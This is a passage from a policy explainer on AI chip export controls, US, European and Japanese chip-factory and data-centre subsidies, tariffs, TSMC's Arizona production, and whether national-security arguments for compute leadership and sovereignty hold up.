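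If copying makes up for the chip shortage, Chinese models should stay close behind American ones but rarely overtake them, and they should fall further behind if American companies find ways to stop the copying. If Chinese methods are more efficient, American companies should be able to adopt them, since Chinese developers usually publish their methods. The AI Futures Project thinks compute therefore decides the outcome, because chips are the main difference left once everyone has the same algorithms. The evidence so far can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a short and stable gap.

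Graylin's main objection is that the controls speed up China's own chip industry by forcing its companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year, and Beijing evidently wants this outcome. It kept the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of the country to protect Huawei's market, even though Chinese companies wanted them. Those chips equal more than two thirds of the compute Huawei will make in 2026.

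It is harder to show that the controls caused China's drive for chip independence. BIS points out that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. American sales might have weakened that effort by taking customers from Huawei, as Nvidia argued, but Beijing refused the H200, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei anyway.

China also looks unlikely to close the gap with its own chips this decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between 2026 and 2030, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The AI Futures Project expects China to make chips in large quantities in the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. So the controls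 could slow China for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

The next two years should provide a better test. Huawei's foreign memory is running out, and the deadline for existing overseas data centres falls in February 2027. If Chinese developers lose much of their compute but stay three or four months behind, compute matters less than the formula implies. If they fall a year behind, the formula is about right. The result will be easy to misread, though, if smuggling replaces the rented chips or Beijing decides to let in the H200s.

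## What is the case for making chips and building data centres at home, and what has it produced?

Governments use export controls to keep compute from rivals, and they have also spent heavily to prevent anyone from cutting off their own supply. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute but makes few of the chips in it, so its programmes concentrate on factories. The European Union has little AI compute or chip manufacturing and is trying to add both. The reasons for building chip factories and data centres differ, and so do the results.

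### Why governments want factories

The main argument is that domestic production would protect the country if foreign supply were cut off. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips of all kinds that it needs, according to The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, the January 2026 proclamation that put a tariff on some advanced chips. If imports stopped, industry and the armed forces would both run short. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to make the country self-sufficient, according to NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal*.

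The proclamation also lists military uses, including radar, electronic warfare and the guidance of missiles and drones. Some of these need chips that survive extreme conditions. A domestic factory also lets the government vet staff and inspect production, which makes it harder for an enemy to tamper with the chips.

A third argument is that engineers learn to raise yields by running a factory, so a country without factories loses people with that skill. Suppliers and universities also tend to cluster around a large plant, and TSMC describes its Arizona site as the centre of such a cluster. Politicians talk more about jobs. The White House expects TSMC's latest expansion to create 10,000 direct jobs and 11,000 indirect ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

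### Why governments want data centres

A data centre at home gives the government legal power over the machines already installed there, though it doesn't protect the country from losing its chip supply. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a host government can tax the operator, inspect the building, enforce rules on where data is stored and demand that the company work with local partners. The government can also bargain more easily with a company that has sunk billions into local buildings than with one that serves customers from another continent.

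Governments also worry about losing access to AI services, which a country can't stockpile. A foreign provider could limit them in a crisis, by choice or on its government's orders. Armed forces that run their own models on home soil avoid this risk and keep their data private. If AI moves income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of the companies' activity may lose tax revenue.

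Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that hosting a data centre doesn't by itself give a country control over it. When Microsoft builds one in Kenya, an American company still runs the site, the chips come from abroad, and the models go out of date unless the provider keeps updating them.

### Grants, tax credits and shares in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories. The Commerce Department negotiated grants with individual companies and agreed to pay them in stages as the companies met construction and production targets.

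| Company | Main sites | Grant agreed in 2024 | What the sites make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico, Oregon | $7.9 billion | Logic, packaging |
| TSMC | Arizona | $6.6 billion | Logic, later packaging |
| Micron | Idaho, New York | $6.2 billion | Memory |
| Samsung | Texas | $4.7 billion | Logic |
| SK Hynix | Indiana | $0.5 billion | HBM packaging |
| Amkor | Arizona | $0.4 billion | Packaging |

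The act's tax credit is worth more than its grants. It originally refunded 25% of what a company spent on a chip factory and its machines. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for plants that open from 2026, but kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a factory module that makes 20,000 2-nanometre wafers a month at $25 billion to $35 billion, so the credit could cover $9 billion to $12 billion of it. By comparison, TSMC's grant is $6.6 billion for three factories. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026, four weeks before the deadline, although it says customer demand determines how fast it builds.

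In August 2025 the Trump administration turned most of Intel's government support into shares. It paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using $5.7 billion of grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a separate award for making defence chips. The government took no board seat, but it can buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. Taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers, but Washington had already promised Intel this money, and the conversion freed the company from most of the construction targets attached to it.

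### Tariffs that mostly don't apply

The 25% tariff of January 2026 covers only a narrow range of advanced logic chips and exempts those bound for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. As a result, computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost duty-free in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act's whole budget for factories.

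Before the proclamation, Lutnick had recommended a second phase, with significant tariffs on a broader range of chips and relief for companies that invest in America. Trump said only that he might consider it. Lutnick has threatened tariffs of up to 100% on foreign chipmakers that don't build in America, according to The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026). Washington had still not published the rates in late November, as UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports. Separate tariffs it proposed that week on 14 economies exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

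A Commerce Department review of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate by a trade association of technology companies that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The association's members would pay the tariff, so they have an interest in a high figure. Still, the administration has avoided the one tariff that would directly affect AI chips, probably because it would slow data-centre construction.

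The threat did help Washington bargain with Taiwan. Under a deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to Thompson Hine (2026). Lutnick said the investment total includes $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged.

In return, companies that build American factories can import chips duty-free. The allowance is 2.5 times planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times actual output afterwards, according to Baker McKenzie. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction, and 30,000 once the plant was running at capacity. If it then used the full allowance, 20,000 of its 50,000 wafers a month, or 40%, would be made in America. The administration wants domestic factories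 to meet the same share of American demand. The allowance is worth little as long as AI chips enter duty-free anyway.

### Faster permits

Easing permits costs the government much less than giving grants. A law of October 2024 exempted many CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. But most of the delay is outside federal control, because states issue air permits and utilities run the grid queues. Texas, for example, froze its permits for two months in 2026.

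States can permit data centres quickly when they choose to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's site in Abilene got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks. At Amazon's site in Indiana, the state handled the air permit during construction, and nearly 500 MW was running within 18 months.

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the best evidence of what the policy can achieve. The company announced it in 2020 as a $12 billion factory and now plans to spend $265 billion there. At the December ceremony, Trump said the total was $365 billion, and TSMC corrected him the same day, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

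| Factory | Process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Receiving machines, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and A16, its successor | Under construction, volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not stated | Preparing the site |
| Fifth | Not stated | Construction just beginning, no production date |

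The dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC plans to eventually bring A14, the process after A16, to Phoenix. It aims to start making A14 chips in 2028 but has given no date for making them in Arizona.

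TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers its first Arizona factory makes. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. If Apple's chips average 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, a wafer holds roughly 640 of them. At a 92% yield, Apple would need about 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC originally planned 20,000 a month for the site, so Apple may be using most of the first factory. Smaller chips, such as those for watches, would need fewer wafers.

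The technology blog Borecraft puts the output of TSMC's Arizona site at 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). That can't be right, because 100,000 a month is roughly the minimum capacity TSMC has set for the whole future cluster, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

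The factory's quality looks good. Borecraft, a weak source, reports a yield of around 92%, a few points higher than on comparable lines in Taiwan, and Chen reports that the factory now contributes to TSMC's profits.

Making chips in Arizona costs more than in Taiwan, though by less than many people expected. AMD's chief executive has said that Arizona chips cost her company 5% to 20% more, according to Borecraft, which also mentions estimates of up to 30%. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in 2025 that making a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more. Machines account for most of the cost of a wafer and have the same price everywhere, and factories are so automated that wages are a tiny part. TSMC expects its overseas factories together to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four points later, according to AllMind. Its gross margin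 was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### The other manufacturers

Intel has put 18A, its most advanced process, into mass production in Arizona. The factory can probably make at most about 40,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026). Intel uses the process mainly for its own processors, so it has added little to the supply of AI chips so far. In 2022 Intel announced a site in Ohio that was due to start production in 2025, but it has since delayed the start to 2030 or later.

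Samsung is equipping a factory in Taylor, Texas, for its 2-nanometre process. It had struggled to find customers until July 2025, when Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it.

Micron plans to produce its first memory wafers at a new factory in Idaho in 2027 and at one in New York around 2030. Those would be the first American plants to relieve the memory shortage. SK Hynix was still building its Indiana plant in August 2026 (photograph in Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). The plant will stack and package HBM, using memory chips that SK Hynix makes in South Korea.

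### Packaging is still in Taiwan

AI chip wafers made in Arizona have had to cross the Pacific for packaging, so the factory would not protect the supply of finished chips if Taiwan were blockaded. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar, but it hasn't said when the plant will open or which chips it will handle. TSMC's current Arizona plans include two packaging plants, and it intends to add more. As of late 2025, Amkor, a packaging company that works with TSMC, planned to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but designers would have to adapt their chips to Intel's own methods.

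### How much American demand could home factories meet?

The wafer figures from the earlier sections allow a rough estimate. Patel expected about 20 GW of new American computing capacity in 2026. Suppose buyers' spending grows only as fast as their cash flow. The compute they buy then grows about 1.8-fold a year, and chips become about 1.26 times as efficient each year, so the power needed grows by:

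1.8 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 1.43 a year

That gives about 41 GW of new capacity in 2028 and 83 GW in 2030. If compute sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, new capacity would be about 80 GW in 2028 and 320 GW in 2030. Patel thinks the world's EUV machines could supply far less than 320 GW, so only the slower case is useful for 2030.

On the supply side, Patel estimates that each gigawatt takes about 61,000 advanced logic wafers (55,000 at 3 nanometres and 6,000 at 5 nanometres). The assumptions here are that each Arizona factory makes 20,000 wafers a month, that two run throughout 2028, and that three to five run in 2030. Five is optimistic, since TSMC has promised only the third by then.

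| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 40,000 | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| AI capacity if every wafer goes to AI | 7.9 GW | 12 to 20 GW |
| Share of American demand | 10% to 19% | 14% to 24% |
| Share if half the wafers go to AI | 5% to 10% | 7% to 12% |

The last row is more realistic, because Apple and makers of ordinary processors also want these wafers. If Intel and Samsung together devoted 20,000 wafers a month to AI chips in 2030, they would add about 4 GW, or five percentage points. Newer processes may need fewer wafers per gigawatt, which would raise the shares.

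These figures cover only logic. American packaging and memory plants will only just be opening in 2028, so the share of AI chips that the United States could make without Asia will be close to zero that year. That share cannot reach 40% by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. In 2030 it will depend mostly on when TSMC's packaging plants open.

Making even a small share of chips at home would matter in an emergency. If Taiwan's supply were cut off, a tenth of the expected new chips would still more than double the world's compute over three years.

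### Is it too expensive?

The extra cost of making chips at home is small for AI buyers. One gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about $1.1 billion of 3-nanometre wafers at $20,000 each. A 20% premium on those wafers would add about $220 million, less than half a percent of the $50 billion that a gigawatt can cost.

The price leaves out what taxpayers contribute. A 35% tax credit on a $30 billion module is worth $10.5 billion. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $8,750 a wafer, or some $530 million per gigawatt. The premium and the subsidy together are then about 1.5% of the cost of a gigawatt. Makers of cheap electronics could not absorb such costs as easily, so the objection is stronger for ordinary chips.

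### Is it too slow?

Delay is a stronger objection. TSMC took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in the last quarter of 2024. It had planned to start production in 2024, announced a delay to 2025, and then slightly beat the revised date. The second factory was originally due in 2026. TSMC later put it back to 2027 or 2028, and in January 2026 settled on the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

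Part of the delay seems specific to building in the United States. TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, roughly a year less than in Arizona, although it uses older and easier processes. Intel's delay in Ohio instead came from a shortage of money and customers, which grants can't fix.

### Are there enough workers, and is it worth it for the jobs?

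In 2023 TSMC blamed the delay to its first factory on a shortage of workers able to install the machines, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan, which angered local unions. The factory has still reached high yields. TSMC now employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and plans to employ 6,000 at its first three factories, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Finding workers will be harder if TSMC, Intel, Amkor and the data-centre builders all hire in Phoenix at once.

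Jobs are a poor reason for the subsidies, however. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant works out at $1.1 million for each of the 6,000 direct jobs. If the original 25% tax credit applied to all $65 billion of spending on those factories, the grant and credit together would come to about $3.8 million a job. Construction and suppliers provide more jobs, but a government that mainly wanted employment could create it for far less money.

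### Would companies have built anyway?

A subsidy wastes money if it pays for a factory that the company would have built without it. TSMC announced the Arizona site two years before the CHIPS Act, though under American pressure and expecting some support. It then added $100 billion to its plans in 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026 with no new grants. Tax credits, tariff threats and customers' fears about Taiwan could all explain those decisions. Wei has said, according to SemiWiki, that TSMC chooses overseas sites based on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support".

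The results suggest that grants helped to start the first factories but mattered less for the later ones. TSMC still seeks help, and has told Texas officials that its decision to build a $22.6 billion factory there depends on a property tax cut, according to The Korea Times. With a gross margin above 65%, the company can probably afford the tax, but officials who refuse the cut risk losing the factory to another state.

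Subsidies can also move production without adding to it. If ASML can't build enough machines, sending an EUV machine to Phoenix means a factory in Taiwan doesn't get it, and the Arizona factory may take longer to put it to use. Home production then makes the chokepoint less dangerous but doesn't ease the bottleneck, and may make it slightly worse for a few years. This criticism applies less to Micron's memory plants, because memory makers were short of clean rooms as well as machines.

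### Europe and Japan

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the EU's auditors cited a European Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7% by then. Intel abandoned plans for a €30 billion factory in Germany that year, despite an offer of about €10 billion in subsidies. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make older kinds of chip for cars and industry, not AI chips.

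Europe's plans for data centres have moved just as slowly. The EU wants up to five "Gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year later construction had not begun on any of them, while OpenAI's site in Abilene had been running an estimated 100,000 chips since December 2025. The EU hosts less than 5% of the world's advanced AI compute.

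Japan has spent heavily on a few projects. It promised TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion, about $8 billion, for two factories in Kumamoto. The first makes chips for cars and cameras, and TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips at the second from 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Japan had also committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip, so it is a much riskier investment than a TSMC factory.

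### Carnegie's alternative

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies share the work. They modelled a 100 MW data centre in ten countries over a 12-year life and found that speed matters more than any subsidy. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, they estimated the following losses:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
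| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

The average project takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second of the ten, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest mostly on public data and many debatable assumptions. Their ranking of delay above electricity prices is more credible because it agrees with the simpler rent calculation for a gigawatt.

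They conclude that governments should stop subsidising electricity for data centres and instead fast-track projects that bring clean power, pay for grid upgrades or agree to cut their use at peak times. Abroad, they want the United States to lead a loose network of allies that speed up each other's investments, invest together in critical minerals and share safety research. Spreading data centres across allies would make use of Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's cool weather and wind, and Australia's sun. It would also lower the risk from local opposition and from attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

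The proposal suits data centres better than chip factories. A developer can build a data centre in any country with power and a functioning permit system, but only a few places have the skills to make advanced chips. Allied data centres would still depend on TSMC. The proposal also requires allies to trust Washington, but Lutnick has threatened tariffs against South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories the network needs most.

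## How well do the national security arguments stand up?

Governments cite national security as the reason for most chip controls, factory subsidies and fast permits for data centres. Supporters argue that a lead in compute brings a lasting strategic lead, that chips made at home are safer than chips made by allies, that concentrated production is a failure governments should correct, and that the security policies AI companies ask for also serve the public. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

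### Does a lead in compute last?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest argument that a lead in compute becomes a durable lead in AI. More compute improves models directly. It also lets companies run more of the experiments that produce better algorithms, and the best models increasingly help to build their successors, so a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. If Washington also stopped those companies from renting chips abroad and copying American models, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

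The earlier formula for the lag between Chinese and American models gives only 7 to 11 months for an 11-fold advantage. It assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, which Anthropic disputes. Suppose instead that followers learn nothing from the leader and must discover every method through their own experiments. Their models are then as good as the leader's were when the leader had the same amount of compute, so:

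lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so an 11-fold advantage gives a lag of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range.

| Compute advantage | Lag if followers learn every method | Lag if they learn none |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 6 to 9 months | 15 months |
| 11-fold | 7 to 11 months | 18 months |
| 25-fold | 10 to 14 months | 24 months |

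China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, and most estimates put its models two to seven months behind. That lag is much closer to the middle column than to the last one. Rented chips and Chinese researchers' own discoveries partly explain why the lag is so short, but American methods evidently spread fast.

Anthropic's lead therefore depends on secrecy at least as much as on chips. At a ratio of seven, stopping every leak would add six to nine months to the lag. Raising the ratio to 25 without stopping any leaks would add four to six months. Washington has since restricted rented chips, as Anthropic wanted. Anthropic also wants a law that clearly bans what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Such a law would not stop methods from spreading through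 published papers and people who change jobs.

Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy every advance, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He is disputing the belief, held by many people in Washington, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, will gain a permanent advantage. Anthropic's claim is more modest. It also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest. The remaining disagreement is over how much a lead of a year or two would be worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

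The strength of the national security arguments depends on how fast armed forces can use new models. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. Graylin adds that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and that it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model 20 months old. If approval takes a year, a 12-month lead gives little advantage over a rival that uses its own models immediately.

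Computer security is the best case for Anthropic, because software can find and fix flaws without any new weapon or doctrine. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Even a short lead gives defenders time to make such repairs, but the lead may be very short. Graylin says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to all users, soon matched Mythos on cyber tests.

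One reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding barely considers AI that rapidly improves itself. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed gives the objection some weight. But faster model development wouldn't by itself make generals or ministries adopt the new models faster.

Anthropic also argues that a clear lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race would skip tests. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Ding is not convinced that a large lead produces safer outcomes, and he thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Pursuing a lead could also provoke a race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that it is already racing.

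The evidence supports a narrower claim than politicians usually make. A large lead in compute probably gives a country better models for several months, and for more than a year if it also keeps its methods secret. Whether those models give it a strategic advantage depends on how quickly its government and companies put them to use.

### Are chips made at home safer than chips from allies?

The best argument for domestic production is that it gives the US government legal authority over the factories. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the government can order a factory in Arizona to fill military orders first, but it can't do the same to a factory in Japan. *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that countries that depend on foreign companies may have their access to AI restricted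 or revoked when politics change. Allies sometimes restrict supplies to each other too, as Japan did in 2019 when it tightened licensing of chipmaking materials for South Korea.

Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead. Governments would list what they depend on at each stage of AI, spread their purchases among several suppliers and partners, and set technical standards that make it easy to switch. Home factories are one of several ways to reduce the danger, and each protects against different threats:

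| Option | Rough cost | Time needed | Protects against | Leaves exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory at home | $30 billion for 20,000 wafers a month | 3 to 4 years | Loss of Taiwan, foreign bans on chip exports | Loss of foreign machines or materials, disasters at home |
| Factories in several allied countries | Similar per factory, with the cost shared | 2.5 to 4 years | Loss of any one country | Allies that keep their chips, loss of shared machines or materials |
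| Six months' stock of AI servers | $400 billion | Years, while factories are full | Any interruption of up to six months | Longer interruptions, ageing chips |
| Six months' stock of logic dies | $11 billion | Years, while factories are full | Loss of wafer production | Loss of memory or packaging |
| Stocks of materials and spare parts | Small | Months | Loss of one supplier | Loss of the factories |
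| Long contracts | Deposits and promises to buy | Weeks | Rivals who offer more in a shortage | War, disasters and export bans |

The two figures for six months' stock assume that the United States adds 20 GW of capacity a year, so the stock would have to cover 10 GW. A gigawatt can cost $50 billion, about 80% of which goes on computing equipment, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. That makes $40 billion a gigawatt, or $400 billion for 10 GW. The 3-nanometre wafers cost $1.1 billion a gigawatt, or $11 billion for 10 GW.

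Stockpiling finished servers makes little sense. Ten gigawatts of idle servers would forgo about $100 billion a year in rent while newer chips made them outdated. It is better for companies to install the servers, which would keep working if Taiwan stopped production. A reserve of logic dies would be far cheaper, but TSMC's production lines are full, so every die stored would be one fewer for current customers. Materials are the best thing to stockpile because they cost little compared with the chips that need them, except for photoresists, which deteriorate in storage.

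Making chips in the United States protects the country's supply from an attack on Taiwan, but the factories still depend on European and Japanese suppliers. If ASML or the Japanese makers of photoresist and insulating film stopped deliveries, factories in Arizona and Taiwan would run short at the same time.

Two sources are also safer than one, even if the one is at home. Suppose a home factory has a 1% chance each year of a long stoppage and an allied factory has a 2% chance. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. A country that moved all its production home would have a 1% chance each year of losing its whole supply. The calculation fails if both factories depend on the same scarce input, so a stock of materials is useful wherever the factories are.

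Domestic chip production is easiest to justify for the armed forces, which need far fewer chips than cloud companies and might need them during a war. For AI chips, American demand is too large for domestic factories to meet soon, so a mix of domestic and allied plants offers more protection for the same money. This works only while the allies trust each other, and Washington's tariff threats against Taiwan and South Korea weaken that trust.

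### What does sovereignty over compute mean?

CSET concludes that full independence in making AI chips is economically and technically out of reach for most countries. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes a common view that a state controls AI only if it can build and own the whole chain. By that standard, only the United States, and to a lesser extent China, can be sovereign, and every other country depends on one or both of them.

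Many governments nevertheless spend money on "sovereign AI", usually on data centres. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Canada's strategy presents domestic infrastructure as the only way to stay competitive. The paper compares such plans with earlier struggles for control of oil.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide the idea into three questions about a country's compute:

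- How much of it is on the country's territory?
- Which country do the companies that own the data centres come from?
- Which country do the companies that supply the chips come from?

A study of nine leading cloud providers with about 70% of the world market found that a country can look sovereign by one measure and dependent by another. A data centre that Microsoft runs in France with Nvidia chips would count as French only by location. If a French company ran it with the same chips, it would count as French by location and operator, but not by chip supplier. Hardly any country outside the United States and China can supply its own advanced AI chips.

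A data centre's location, ownership and chip supply each involve a different danger. A government can inspect, tax and regulate machines on its territory. Ownership matters because American and Chinese laws can require their companies to hand over data they store in other countries. Chip supply determines whether the data centre can grow.

Counting data centres can hide these differences. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the Oxford group found AI chips from the major public clouds in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to running models rather than training them. Of 132 cloud regions with AI chips, 27 were in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Europe is about level with the United States by that count, but it hosts less than 5% of the world's advanced AI compute, while the United States hosts about three quarters.

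None of the three questions covers the models themselves. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. This is one consultancy's account and needs confirmation from a better source. If it is right, even a country with its own data centres and chips would have lost access to those models, though it might have been able to switch to an open model that it ran itself. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a government trying to avoid dependence on Washington might come to rely on Chinese developers for new versions.

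Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer a more ambitious reason to host compute. They compare hosting to membership of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off. But a shutdown would lose the compute's owners money, and they might never build there again, so the threat would be credible only in a serious crisis.

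Huynh's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* sensibly proposes that governments considering such spending decide which kind of sovereignty a project protects, how much of the other kinds it gives up, and whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere. By that test, a €1 billion data centre full of American chips might be good value for protecting health records but poor value for protecting against an American export ban.

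### Is concentration a failure that governments should correct?

Concentration mostly has ordinary economic causes. A factory module for 20,000 advanced wafers a month costs about $30 billion, whether or not it is busy. Over five years at full capacity it makes 1.2 million wafers, so the building and machines cost $25,000 a wafer, or $50,000 a wafer at half capacity. A manufacturer with many customers can keep its lines full and charge less, which brings it more customers.

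Experience adds to the advantage. If 90% of an established firm's dies work and only 60% of a newcomer's do, the newcomer pays 50% more for each working die. The newcomer can improve only by making more chips, but customers don't want to buy from it until it has improved. Intel and Samsung have struggled to attract customers for this reason.

Varas and colleagues estimated in 2021 that making every region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. A trade association whose members earn a great deal from foreign sales helped write the study. But costs would surely rise, because each region would have to pay for factories too large for its own demand.

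These causes explain TSMC's dominance in advanced chips better than they explain why most of its factories are in Taiwan. Economists also point to clusters of engineers and suppliers, and TSMC's research centre is in Taiwan. But its first Arizona factory has reportedly matched Taiwanese yields at a cost 5% to 20% higher. TSMC could therefore spread its production over several countries fairly cheaply, but creating a second TSMC would be very expensive and might not succeed.

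The argument for government action is that companies have too little reason to spread their factories across different countries. A chip buyer keeps all the money it saves by using the cheapest supplier but bears only a small part of the damage if production in Taiwan stops. The rest falls on other companies, their workers and taxpayers. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for a subsidy.

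By a rough calculation, such a subsidy would roughly break even if the chance of a blockade is 1% a year and the subsidized factories would prevent a fifth of the damage. In the 2026 edition of Bloomberg Economics' model, a year-long blockade would cost the US 3.2% of GDP, or about $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year, of which the factories would save about $2 billion. The grant and the original tax credit for TSMC's first three Arizona factories come to about $23 billion, or $2.3 billion a year over ten years.

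The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. The subsidy looks like a bargain at a 3% yearly chance and wasteful at 0.3%. The assumption that it would prevent a fifth of the damage is probably optimistic, because much of Bloomberg's estimate comes from lost trade and falling markets, which American factories would do little to protect. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out earthquakes and the extra bargaining power Washington would have in a crisis.

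Critics of diversification add that mutual dependence may restrain governments, because if two countries each control something the other needs, both lose by cutting it off. The events of 2025 fit this idea. Washington halted sales of chip design software to China, Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, and both soon retreated. Graylin warns that as the American and Chinese chip industries separate, Washington will have less leverage in later negotiations.

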